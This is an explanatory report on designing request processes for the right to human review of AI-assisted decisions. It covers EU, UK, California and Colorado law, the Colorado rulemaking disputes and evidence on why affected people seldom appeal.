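# Making the Right to Human Review of AI Decisions Usable: Designing the Request Process

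## The right to human review and the flow that delivers it

A right to human review lets a person ask a human to reconsider a decision that an AI system made, or helped to make, about them. Organisations use such systems to rank job applicants, assess loans and decide who qualifies for benefits. The system's output may itself be the decision, or a member of staff may see it before deciding. Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and, from January 2027, Colorado contain versions of the right, but they differ on which decisions it covers. Some cover only decisions that are solely automated, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement.

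Human review here means reconsideration by a person who has both the authority and the information to change the decision. An employee who can see a score but not the application behind it does not qualify, and neither does one who can see the whole file but cannot change the outcome. The affected person is the person asking for review. The organisation is the body that uses the AI system and is responsible for the decision (statutes often call it the "deployer" or "controller"). An adverse decision refuses, ends, reduces or worsens something the affected person sought or had.

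The right to human review is of little use to someone who never learns that an AI system was involved, cannot find where to send a request, or sends one and hears nothing back. Whether people can use the right depends largely on simple things such as a message, a form, a reference number, and a date.

### An applicant with fifteen months of experience

In an invented case set in Colorado in early 2027, a woman applies for a job that requires at least twelve months of relevant experience. She has fifteen, four in her current job and eleven with an earlier employer. The company's screening tool counts only her current job, records four months, and ranks her low. A recruiter works from the top of the ranked list and never opens her application. On 1 March the company rejects her.

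The four-month and twelve-month figures come from Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. Thornhill used them to show what makes a reason useful. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who learns about the four months can question the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or the inference it drew. Each of these is a ground, a specific reason why the decision may be wrong. The woman in the example has a very good ground because the record is wrong by eleven months, but on 1 March she does not know about the error.

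The date matters because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which extends review rights to job applicants, applies only to decisions from 1 January 2027. The example also assumes that the state can enforce the act. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that a court order was holding back enforcement in early December 2026.

### Five kinds of request

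People who object to an AI decision can ask for an explanation, a correction of their data, an opt-out, intervention by an outside body, or a human review. Human review is the only one of these in which the organisation itself has a person decide again.

An explanation would show the applicant that she was rejected because she had four months on record and needed twelve. It would not reverse the rejection, but she could use it to contest the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) found wide agreement that people need an explanation before they can contest a decision, because it supplies their grounds. A dispute in Houston shows the effect of withholding one. Seven teachers and their union argued that they could not "meaningfully challenge" the loss of their contracts (Pursuit, *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?*, 2021). An algorithm had scored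 the teachers' performance, and its maker treated the equations and decision rules as trade secrets.

Some explanations also don't help a person challenge a decision. Computer scientists have built tools that list the changes a person could make to get a different output from a model, an approach they call recourse. Lyons and colleagues note that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the original decision was correct. Such a tool would advise the applicant to gain eight more months of experience, which doesn't help someone who already has fifteen.

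She needs both a correction and a human review. In a correction request, she would ask the company to replace four months with fifteen, but the company can amend a database entry without reopening the decision that relied on it. The Colorado act treats correction and human review as separate entitlements, and it does not oblige an organisation to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The company could therefore fix the months and leave both the low ranking and the rejection in place. A review without a correction can also fail, because a reviewer who works from the uncorrected record will see four months and reject her again.

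An opt-out comes before the decision. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, public guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says a person can ask an organisation not to subject them to certain solely automated decisions. It lists human intervention and challenge separately, as things the organisation should offer when it does decide by automated means. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK rules on such decisions, but this difference in timing does not depend on the details. An opt-out might have helped the applicant in February, if she had known about the tool, but by March it was too late.

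She could also complain to an outside body such as a regulator, an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Lyons and colleagues distinguish this external review from internal review, which the organisation carries out itself. The organisation is usually best placed to reverse its own decision quickly, but it is also judging its own work. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom they quote, doubts that a company whose interests diverge from its users' will provide a fair process. Courts are independent, though slow and expensive. Outside bodies also differ in how much they can help an individual. Under the Colorado act, only the attorney general can enforce the review right, and the act creates no new private right to sue. A complaint might therefore lead to action against the company without getting the applicant an interview.

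By requesting human review, the applicant asks a person at the company to decide again whether to interview her, this time using the correct dates. Lyons and colleagues list several forms this review could take: the reviewer could check the input data, check how the algorithm worked, or make a completely new decision, in which case someone has to settle whether the reviewer may rely on the information the algorithm used. Checking the inputs would probably be enough for this applicant, as long as the reviewer then acts on the result. It would not help a candidate whose record was accurate but who objected that the twelve-month threshold was senseless.

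People do not sort their requests into these categories before they write. "I have more experience than that, please look again" is both a correction request and a review request. If the company logs it only as a data correction, it may answer promptly but never reconsider the rejection.

### How challenge became a design problem

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain solely automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It does not specify how a review should run. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), the legal scholar Marco Almada identified problems with both the scope and the practical use of such rights. It is unclear whether they cover only decisions made without human involvement or also those that automated processing effectively shapes. People may also lack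 the information they need to exercise these rights, and the human who intervenes may introduce their own biases.

Almada proposed "contestability by design", in which developers treat the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes him as saying that, at a minimum, users and third parties must be able to effectively seek human intervention in a particular decision. He also wanted the people a system would affect to help design it, so that fewer decisions would need challenging.

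Another legal scholar, Sarra (2020), argued in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the right to contest cannot be reduced to a right to human intervention or to general opposition to an outcome. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a later design study, interprets Sarra as requiring a "dialectical exchange" between the two sides, so a human in the loop is not enough on its own. A request process must therefore let the affected person give reasons, and the reply must address them.

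Lyons and colleagues then studied what institutions expected contesting a decision to involve. In 2019 the Australian government published a discussion paper on AI ethics that included contestability as a core principle, and it received more than 130 written submissions. The researchers read the 116 public ones and analysed the 65 that used terms such as "appeal", "redress" or "contest". Together, these submissions described a process that begins when someone makes a decision. The person affected learns of the decision, learns that they can contest it, and gets an explanation. A pathway then leads them to a review, which produces a new outcome that they may also be able to contest.

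Respondents asked only that the pathway be clear. None described what it might look like, not even whether a person would use a screen or write a letter. This is striking because many respondents were organisations likely to run such processes. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, and Lyons and colleagues caution that many voices were missing, including those of the vulnerable communities that algorithmic decisions affect most severely.

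Not every respondent regarded human review as an obvious good. National Australia Bank warned that having a human remake the decision could introduce "undue bias" and produce results that nobody could reproduce. Others raised fatigue, complacency and the volume of reviews. These are fair objections to badly run review, and they bear on who reviews and how. They are weaker as objections to having review at all, because a person with the file open can spot errors like the applicant's missing eleven months.

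Evidence from psychology suggests that it matters how a review is done as well as whether one happens. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, draw on research into procedural justice, the study of how people judge the fairness of a process. People see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it than when someone new does.

In *Contestable AI by Design*, the design researcher Kars Alfrink and his colleagues (2022) gathered this scattered literature into a framework. It has five features of a contestable system: built-in safeguards, interactive controls for correcting or overriding outputs, explanations, intervention requests, and tools for outside scrutiny. It also includes six development practices, from anticipating impacts to third-party oversight. A process for requesting human review draws mainly on explanations and intervention requests.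 Intervention requests cover human review itself, supportive channels where people can talk to someone in real time, representation by third parties, collective action, and the exchange of arguments that Sarra had called for. The framework is preliminary and comes from a literature review, so it is more useful as a list of possible components than as a tested process.

Even a good process for individual requests has limits, and Australia's "robo-debt" scheme is the standard cautionary example. For four years the government used automated data-matching to raise welfare debts and pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, but Lyons and colleagues report that the scheme continued, that many people never contested their debts, and that the government conceded the scheme was unlawful only after a class action. They conclude that contesting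 should be the last line of defence. A usable review process can correct the applicant's rejection, but the company has to check for itself whether the same tool is dropping earlier jobs from hundreds of other applications.

### The stages of a guided flow

A guided flow takes a person step by step from learning of a decision to submitting a request and receiving a result. At each step, the person provides only what is needed. The flow specifies the pathway that the Australian submissions left undefined. Each of its eight stages can fail in a different way.

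1. Notice. The organisation sends a decision notice, a message with the outcome, the reasons and the way to challenge it. The applicant may get a courteous refusal with no hint that a tool ranked her.
2. Entry. She moves from the notice to the place where a request begins. The link may lead to a general privacy page, or to an account that the company closed when it rejected her.
3. Request. She identifies the decision, gives her ground and adds any evidence. The form may demand details that only the company holds, or offer no space for the missing eleven months.
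4. Acknowledgement. The organisation confirms that it has received the request, with a reference and a date for the answer. Without this she cannot show that she asked, or tell when an answer is overdue.
5. Tracking. She can see where the request stands, and add to it if the reviewer needs more. The request may sit in a queue while the company fills the job, unless the company agrees to a pause, which means holding back the effect of the decision until the review ends.
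6. Review. A person with authority and information reconsiders the decision. The reviewer may open the same ranked list, see the same four months and agree with the tool.
7. Result. The organisation gives her the outcome and its reasons. She may receive one line confirming the rejection, with no sign that anyone read her evidence.
8. Next step. The organisation puts a changed decision into effect or, if nothing has changed, directs her to any further route. It may accept that she has fifteen months of experience and have no vacancy left to offer her.

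Losses at these stages compound. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five people get through each one. About half would make it past the third stage and submit a request, and only about one in six would complete the eighth. An organisation that counts only the requests reaching its reviewers would miss everyone who dropped out earlier, and could easily mistake a short queue for a sign that few people had objections.

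On 1 March the applicant has not yet reached the first stage. The Colorado act gives the company thirty days from the decision to send her the notice, and the company may well have finished interviewing by the end of the month.

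## What the law requires of a review process

The Colorado act sets the deadline for the applicant's notice, but statutes that grant a right to human review rarely describe a form, an inbox or a queue. A design team has to work these out from the legal text. For each law, it needs to know who may request a review, which decisions they may ask about, how they may submit the request, when the organisation must answer, and when it may refuse. For example, the definition of a covered decision determines which rejection emails need a link to the request form, and the deadline for answering becomes a timer that someone has to monitor.

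| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the right | How a request may be made | Deadlines | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 22(3) | People whose personal data an organisation uses to decide about them | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, resting on a contract or explicit consent | No set form; free of charge, and the organisation must make it easy | One month; two more for complex or numerous requests, with reasons given in the first month | Decisions authorised by EU or national law, which carry that law's own safeguards; manifestly unfounded or excessive requests |
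| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, in the UK | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No set form; the organisation must provide a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision | One month, extendable by two, as for other data rights | Separate regimes for law enforcement and the intelligence services |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users of online platforms, and people who report content to them | A platform's decision on illegal content or a breach of its terms, such as a removal, a suspension or a refusal to act on a report | Electronically and free, for at least six months after the decision | No fixed number of days; the platform must act without undue delay | Micro and small enterprises; people who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints |
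| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | People who work through a digital labour platform, whether or not they are employees | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | By the worker or a representative; national law adds the detail | Written reply within two weeks | Workers who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (explanation only) | People subject to a decision based on a listed high-risk system | Legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | No set form | None fixed | Critical infrastructure; cases where other EU law already gives the right |
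| California's privacy regulations | California residents dealing with a business above certain size or data thresholds | A significant decision in which technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | An opt-out through at least two methods, or a human appeal instead | After an opt-out, 15 business days to stop using the technology | Some tools for hiring, admission and the allocation of work |
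| Colorado SB 26-189 | Employees, job applicants living in Colorado, and others seeking covered opportunities there | An adverse decision that the technology materially influenced | Through the process in the decision notice; the August draft rules required two methods | Notice in 30 days; confirmation of a request in 10; review in 45 | Review only "to the extent commercially reasonable"; sector exemptions |

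Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It is easily mistaken for a right to review, but it does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. In a guided flow, the explanation belongs with the reasons in the decision notice.

### Which laws apply now

The GDPR's provisions have applied since 2018, and Article 20 of the Digital Services Act has covered online platforms generally since February 2024. The provisions in the other rows are newer.

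In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The old article allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects in only three situations. The new articles allow them more widely, apart from tight limits on sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell people about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Since June 2026 organisations must also make it easy to complain about their handling of personal data, and must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. A letter from a rejected applicant may be both a complaint and a request for human intervention, so whoever opens it needs to be able to start both processes.

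The ICO consulted in 2026 on draft guidance about the new articles. A team should check whether a final version has replaced the draft before copying examples from it. The guidance helps teams interpret the articles, but the legal duty comes from the articles themselves.

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. A delivery company with couriers in six countries therefore has six national laws to read, some of which may be late. The directive's two-week limit is the shortest fixed deadline in the table for a full reply to a request, and it is a sensible planning figure even where a country has not yet passed its law.

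It is debatable whether people can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the AI Act's main duties for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same classification of systems. Anyone hoping to use the right would be safer assuming that it starts in December 2027, though an organisation would be wise to have explanations ready sooner.

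California's privacy regulations and Colorado's act both start to apply on 1 January 2027. SB 947, a 2026 California bill on employers' use of automated decision systems, is separate from those regulations. It concentrates on discipline and dismissal, so employers should check its status before they settle a process for those decisions.

### When a person also took part in the decision

The laws differ most over decisions in which a human played some role. Under the GDPR, the right to human intervention applies to solely automated decisions, which would seem to exclude any case where a member of staff clicked the final button. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The UK test is whether human involvement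 was meaningful, taking into account how far the decision came from profiling.

California sets a strict standard for human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If such a person takes part, the regulations do not treat the tool as automated decision-making technology.

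The applicant with fifteen months of experience would probably meet that requirement, because the recruiter never opened her application. But under an exception, California requires neither an opt-out nor a human appeal for a tool that an employer uses solely to assess ability to perform the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. She could argue that a tool that ignores an earlier job does not work, but she would have to win that argument before the company owed her a human review. She might still be able to use a separate right of access to see the tool's output and how the company used it.

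Colorado's threshold is much lower. The Colorado General Assembly extended the right to decisions that a tool "materially influences". The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, which it can do by ranking, scoring or recommending. The right still applies when a recruiter takes part in the decision. Staney reports that, under the adopted rules, an output about a person, such as a rank or score, counts as a material influence by default if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision.

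An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the decision departed from the tool's output also helps. In an example from the adopted rules, a hiring manager interviews the candidates, studies their work and sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it. If the manager relies on the tool's ranking alone and picks whoever came first, the employer cannot rebut it.

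Business groups strongly opposed this part of the rules. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted a stricter test modeled on California's. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, criticized the October version. That version presumed influence when a decision-maker had seen an output and the outcome matched it. He argued that this "conflates correlation with causation". For example, a recruiter who saw the tool's output but reached the same view independently would trigger the presumption.

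He is right that agreement alone proves little. But the employer knows what its recruiter read and the applicant does not, so it seems reasonable to ask the employer for evidence of that. A California-style threshold would also be hard for applicants to use, because they would have to find out how carefully the recruiter had read their file before they knew whether they could ask for a review.

Crenshaw also proposed a change that would affect the applicant more directly: excluding tools that only apply criteria humans have set in advance, such as an eligibility threshold, because these tools exercise no discretion. Suppose the company's tool had used a plain rule that rejected anyone with fewer than twelve months of experience. It would still have misread the applicant's fifteen months as four, but the act would not have covered it, and the applicant would have lost the right to ask a person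 to check.

The presumption suggests that the company should by default send the notice and the review link whenever anyone involved in an adverse decision saw a score or ranking, rather than leave recruiters to judge case by case whether the score swayed them. To exempt cases where it could rebut the presumption, the company would have to collect evidence on each one, which may well cost more than offering the review.

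### Channels and deadlines in Colorado

The act contains few instructions about the request process. The thirty-day notice must explain the person's rights and how to use them, and the legislature left the attorney general to adopt rules on the rest by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, informal comments closed on 13 July 2026 and the first full draft followed on 11 August. An interim draft came out on 6 October, and a public hearing followed on 26 October. According to Staney, the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December.

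Three provisions of the August draft matter most for the flow. The organisation had to confirm receipt of a review request within 10 days and explain how it would process the request. It had to complete the review and respond within 45 days of the request. It also had to offer at least two ways to make a request.

Staney reports that the adopted rules kept the 10-day and 45-day limits and a ban on using AI to assist in the review. He says they allow 15 days to answer a request for further information about the tool. The August draft had required an immediate answer online or by telephone, and an answer within ten business days by post or email. A team should confirm how many request methods the adopted text requires before treating two as the legal minimum. Building two is reasonable either way, since California requires at least two for its opt-out and some people cannot use a web form.

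The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required these channels to reflect how people normally dealt with the organisation. An organisation with a website or app had to take requests there. People had to be able to send a request at any hour, in a minimal number of steps. Someone with the knowledge and ability to process requests had to monitor each channel regularly. The organisation could require a person to log in to an existing account, but not to create a new one.

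The last of these rules is hard to apply to the applicant if the company closed her recruitment account when it rejected her, because it could not make her open another. Under the draft, the company could still meet the online requirement by sending her an electronic notice with a personalised link straight to a web form, even if the form appeared nowhere on the public site.

The draft also required a single mechanism for review and the other rights in the act. A person who corrected their data could ask for reconsideration, and the organisation then had to redo the decision with the corrected data and send the result. This addresses the case where a company changes four months to fifteen in its database but leaves the rejection in place. Whatever the final wording, a form for correcting data should also ask whether the person wants the decision reconsidered.

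If the company sends the applicant its notice on the last permitted day, she hears on 31 March. If she asks for a review that day, the company must confirm by 10 April and has until 15 May to give her a result, 75 days after the rejection. This would be lawful, but by then somebody else may have been doing the job for a month. The August draft tried to reduce this problem by requiring a pause where possible. A company that wants its review to matter in hiring needs to set shorter internal targets for both the notice and the review.

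An organisation that works under several of these laws would usually do better with one intake process than with a separate process for each law. A rule should assign each request the shortest deadline that applies. The deadline would be two weeks for a request from a courier in Spain and 45 days for one from an applicant in Denver, and neither person would have to know which law they were using. The timer should start when the request reaches the organisation by any channel, including a letter to the wrong department, because a limit that runs from receipt allows no extra time for internal forwarding.

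Neither the Colorado act nor the August draft sets a deadline for requesting review. The act does require organisations to keep compliance records for at least three years after the decision. If a company deleted application files after six months and kept only the ranking, a reviewer would have little to consider. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is clearer about timing. Users must have access to the complaint system for at least six months from the day the platform tells them about the decision.

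### Who falls outside the Colorado right

Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's act has no exclusion for small organisations and also applies to nonprofits. The act does exclude advertising, content moderation, cybersecurity and fraud prevention, along with low-stakes routine decisions such as scheduling. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. A summariser that adds a score or a recommendation may be covered.

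The act treats several regulated sectors differently. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms and external data count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Most of the act does not apply to health organizations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but one that uses a tool covered by the act to decide on financial assistance must tell patients how to request a review where one is available. Schools subject to the federal student-records law can use their existing procedures if these offer correction and reconsideration. Creditors can include the Colorado information in the notices that federal law already requires when they refuse credit.

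The insurance and health exemptions do not cover employment decisions. A hospital may owe a patient no review under the act, yet owe one to a nurse whose job application its screening tool ranked low. Software therefore has to switch the request process on or off by type of decision, not for the whole organisation.

The organisation also needs information that only its supplier may have. The act requires developers to give organisations using their tools instructions for human review (where applicable), known limitations, and the information reasonably necessary for the notices. It is best to ask for these before signing a contract. If the applicant's employer cannot find out that the tool counted only current jobs, its reviewer may not be able to either.

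### The dispute over "to the extent commercially reasonable"

The act entitles the applicant to an opportunity for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", but does not define the phrase. A company could read it as permission to refuse any review that costs more than it is worth to the company. The phrase could also mean that the company must always provide some review, and that cost limits only how thorough the review is. The words "to the extent" fit the second reading a little better, but they do not rule out the first.

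The August draft listed seven factors for judging whether a review was commercially reasonable and said that no single one should decide. Two were how much harm the decision did to the person and whether it could be reversed. Two more were the type of review required and the value of looking at the primary evidence. The other three were the organisation's size and capacity, the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. The organisation had to show with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable.

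The draft went further for the most serious cases, presuming that a review was reasonable where the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. The Colorado Department of Law gave the example of a tenant whose landlord refused to renew her lease after a tool counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared her of. The landlord would have to review the evidence unless it could prove that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The last exception is strange, since it is hard to see how a landlord could know that the evidence would make no difference without examining it.

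A second example, by contrast, involves a lighter review. A shop's tool refuses a customer a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer checks that the tool worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without going through the underlying evidence. The draft therefore seems to allow for both lighter and heavier reviews, which fits the reading that limits the depth of review.

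The applicant's case would fall between these two. The draft did not say whether a job is a basic human need, so the seven factors would probably apply. The harm is real, and the company can reverse it only while the vacancy is open. Checking two employment dates takes minutes and could change the outcome. Even a small employer would struggle to call that check unreasonable, but the cost might justify refusing to audit the whole ranking system for one applicant.

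Business groups in technology, banking and other fields told the attorney general at the October hearing that the timetable was too tight and that the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the date the duties begin, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates. He also complained, with some justification, that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs.

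He argued that the October draft's rules on review were more prescriptive than the statute, which he said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statutory definition also requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence, to have enough information to understand the output, and not to default to it. Rules that spelled out those requirements did not add new ones, though particular details are still open to argument.

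The objections about cost reflect a worry about volume. A tool can reject thousands of people in an afternoon, and a human reviewer cannot reconsider those decisions at the same speed. The workload depends heavily on how many people ask for a review. One employer in the August draft uses a tool to pick 10 interviewees from 87 applicants. If all 77 rejected applicants requested a review and each review took half an hour, the work would take about 39 hours. If one in twenty asked, it would take about two. For a large company with 100,000 rejections a year, that lower rate would mean 5,000 reviews and 2,500 hours of work, enough for between one and two full-time staff.

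These rates are invented, but the exercise suggests that organisations should estimate demand before claiming that it will overwhelm them. It also shows why the draft's reference to *marginal* cost matters. One more review usually costs little. A company that cites the total cost of all possible reviews is assuming that everyone it rejected will ask for one, and if they did, that would be a reason to examine the tool more closely.

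Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in filing comments to that effect, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the October hearing. They have a good argument on this phrase in particular, because the organisation that made the decision also judges whether reviewing it is reasonable, and a person who is refused cannot sue under the act. If the phrase came with no factors for judging reasonableness and no burden of proof, a company could refuse requests with a standard sentence about resources, and probably nobody outside the company would challenge it.

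A small employer with one manager may have no second person who understands the tool, and the factors on capacity and available reviewers exist for such cases. But a lack of staff is a better reason for a simpler review, perhaps by the owner reading the application, than for no review.

Staney links to a law-firm summary of the adopted rules whose title mentions a "commercial reasonableness roadmap" for human review, so the rules evidently still include some guidance on the phrase. A team should take the exact factors, the burden and any presumption from the adopted text, not the August one. Its process can follow the same logic either way. To refuse a review as "not commercially reasonable", staff should have to record which lighter form of review they considered, what it would have cost, and why even that was too much, rather than just select the reason from a menu.

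### Enforcement and the xAI case

Before acting on a violation, the attorney general must normally give the organisation sixty days to cure it if a cure seems possible. This requirement does not cover knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. Crenshaw wanted the rules to define knowing or repeated violations as systemic or uncorrected ones, which would exclude a company's isolated mistakes. He also reports that the state promised, in a letter accompanying the October draft, to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations come into compliance, but he points out that such a policy statement does not bind later decisions.

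The state appears to have few resources for enforcement. For the 2026–27 financial year, the Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the department of law would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on the actions filed and the cure periods offered. Until then, outsiders will have little systematic evidence of whether anyone is enforcing the review right.

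A court case is currently holding up all enforcement. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over Colorado's earlier AI act, which SB 26-189 has since replaced. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended. According to Staney, the suspension will end two weeks after the judge rules. Both treat the order as covering the new act, although the suit began against the old one. An organisation that plans to rely on the order should have a lawyer read it.

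Despite the suspension, the act still applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. A company that waits for the ruling could have two weeks to prepare a notice, a form and a confirmation, and to train reviewers. The sixty-day cure period might stretch that to about ten weeks. That period would help a company fix a broken link or a missing paragraph in a notice, but it would do much less for an applicant whose request went unanswered in April and who lost the job to someone else in May.

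## Why people do not ask for a review

Most people who receive an adverse decision probably never challenge it, but estimates of the share who do challenge range from less than 1% to about half. The most complete figures come from health insurance in the United States, where many insurers must report denials and appeals to the federal government. These figures include both human and automated denials, so they reflect how people respond to denials in general.

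The lowest estimate comes from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF of plans sold on the federal insurance website. In 2024, these insurers refused about 85 million claims for care that patients had already received within their plan's network. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or about three in every thousand. KFF calculates that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed decisions, although its raw counts give 63%.

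This appeal rate makes patients look more passive than they are. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, a category that includes duplicate claims, and nobody needs to appeal the rejection of a duplicate. A claim also still counts as denied if the clinic files a new one and the insurer pays it.

Patients have more at stake when an insurer refuses prior authorisation, which is approval of a treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that 11.5% of refusals were appealed in the private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older people.

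Appeal rates are much higher in surveys. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults in 2025. One in five recalled that they or a family member had been denied care recommended by a doctor in the past year, and about half of those had appealed. People probably remember the denials that hurt them and forget the others, which would raise the rate.

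People may also call something an appeal when the insurer would not. *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims* (Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues, 2023) reported that 84% of people with a denied claim had done something about their biggest insurance problem, such as phoning the insurer, but only 15% had filed a formal appeal.

Social media users appeal removals of their posts at rates close to the Commonwealth Fund's figure. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, Sarah Myers West (2018) surveyed 519 people whose content or accounts had been moderated by platforms; 230 had appealed and 245 had not. In the survey for *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* (2024), about a quarter of respondents said a platform had deleted something they posted, and nearly half of those had appealed.

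| Decisions | Share challenged | Result for those who challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims refused after care, 2024 (KFF) | About 0.3% | Insurers upheld 66% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation refusals, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | Insurers reversed 80.7%, wholly or partly |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorisation refusals, 2022 (KFF) | 6.4% | 28.7% reversed |
| Denials that privately insured adults recalled, 2025 (Commonwealth Fund) | About half | Before care: 30% got the care, 25% an alternative. After care: 33% got a smaller bill or none |
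| Denied claims that insured adults recalled, 2023 (Pollitz and colleagues) | 15%, by formal appeal | Not reported |
| Content that platforms deleted (*Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*) | About 48% | 30% got a response they found satisfactory |

In 2025, the largest US health insurers reversed 67% of the prior authorisation refusals that patients or doctors appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The 67% may not reflect a real fall from the previous year's 80.7%, because it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so there is no matching appeal rate for 2025. We also can't infer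 from these reversal rates how many unchallenged refusals were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

A low appeal rate also does not mean that people agree with the decisions. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate.

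*Administrative Burden* (2018), by the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, divides the burdens of dealing with an institution into three kinds, which help explain why people do not ask for a review. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service or right exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a sense of powerlessness. The book is about public services, but a private company's review process can impose all three. The distinction matters to a design team because shortening the form does not help people who do not know they can request a review.

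### Learning costs

The applicant with fifteen months of experience knows that the company rejected her but not that a tool ranked her, so it won't occur to her to use her right to human review. There is little evidence on how many people are in her position. The insurance surveys cover only people who already know about a denial, and they do not separate automated denials from others.

Content moderation offers a partial comparison. EFF, a digital rights group, found that platforms increasingly let users appeal removals, but very few fully committed to notifying users when they removed content. Users who knew of a removal often guessed at the reason. *Unfriending Censorship* (Anderson, Stender and colleagues, 2016) analysed 161 reports about takedowns that users of several large platforms sent to a website. Many blamed complaints from other users, while others suspected algorithms or political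 bias at the company. A user who guesses wrongly may base an appeal on a malicious complaint that nobody made.

There is much better evidence that many people do not know about the right itself. Pollitz and colleagues found that 69% of people with denied claims did not know whether they had appeal rights. Many people also do not know that they may be able to take a refusal to an outside reviewer. In the same 2023 survey, according to KFF, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to such a review, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they did not. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34% believed they had this right.

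In a Commonwealth Fund survey, 34% of people who did not appeal a prior authorisation refusal were not sure they had the right to, and 32% did not know whom to contact, according to AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026). The figures were higher in the foundation's 2023 survey. TechTarget reported that 45% of people who had not challenged a coverage denial did not know their rights and 40% were unsure whom to contact. The two surveys may have grouped denials differently, so the gap is weak evidence that awareness has improved.

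Awareness of data protection rights was also low, according to Open Rights Group (2020), a British campaign organisation. According to heise's *GDPR*, a news report on a review by European regulators, many organisations told the German authorities that they had received few requests for access to personal data. The authorities took this as a sign that the public did not know the right well enough. In the private sector, most of the requests grew out of legal disputes.

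People who are told they can appeal may still not know how. *Designing for Contestation* reports that some of the users West surveyed had received a message saying they could appeal, but no instructions for doing so. About half of the users who reported takedowns to Anderson and colleagues but did not appeal them said they did not know how.

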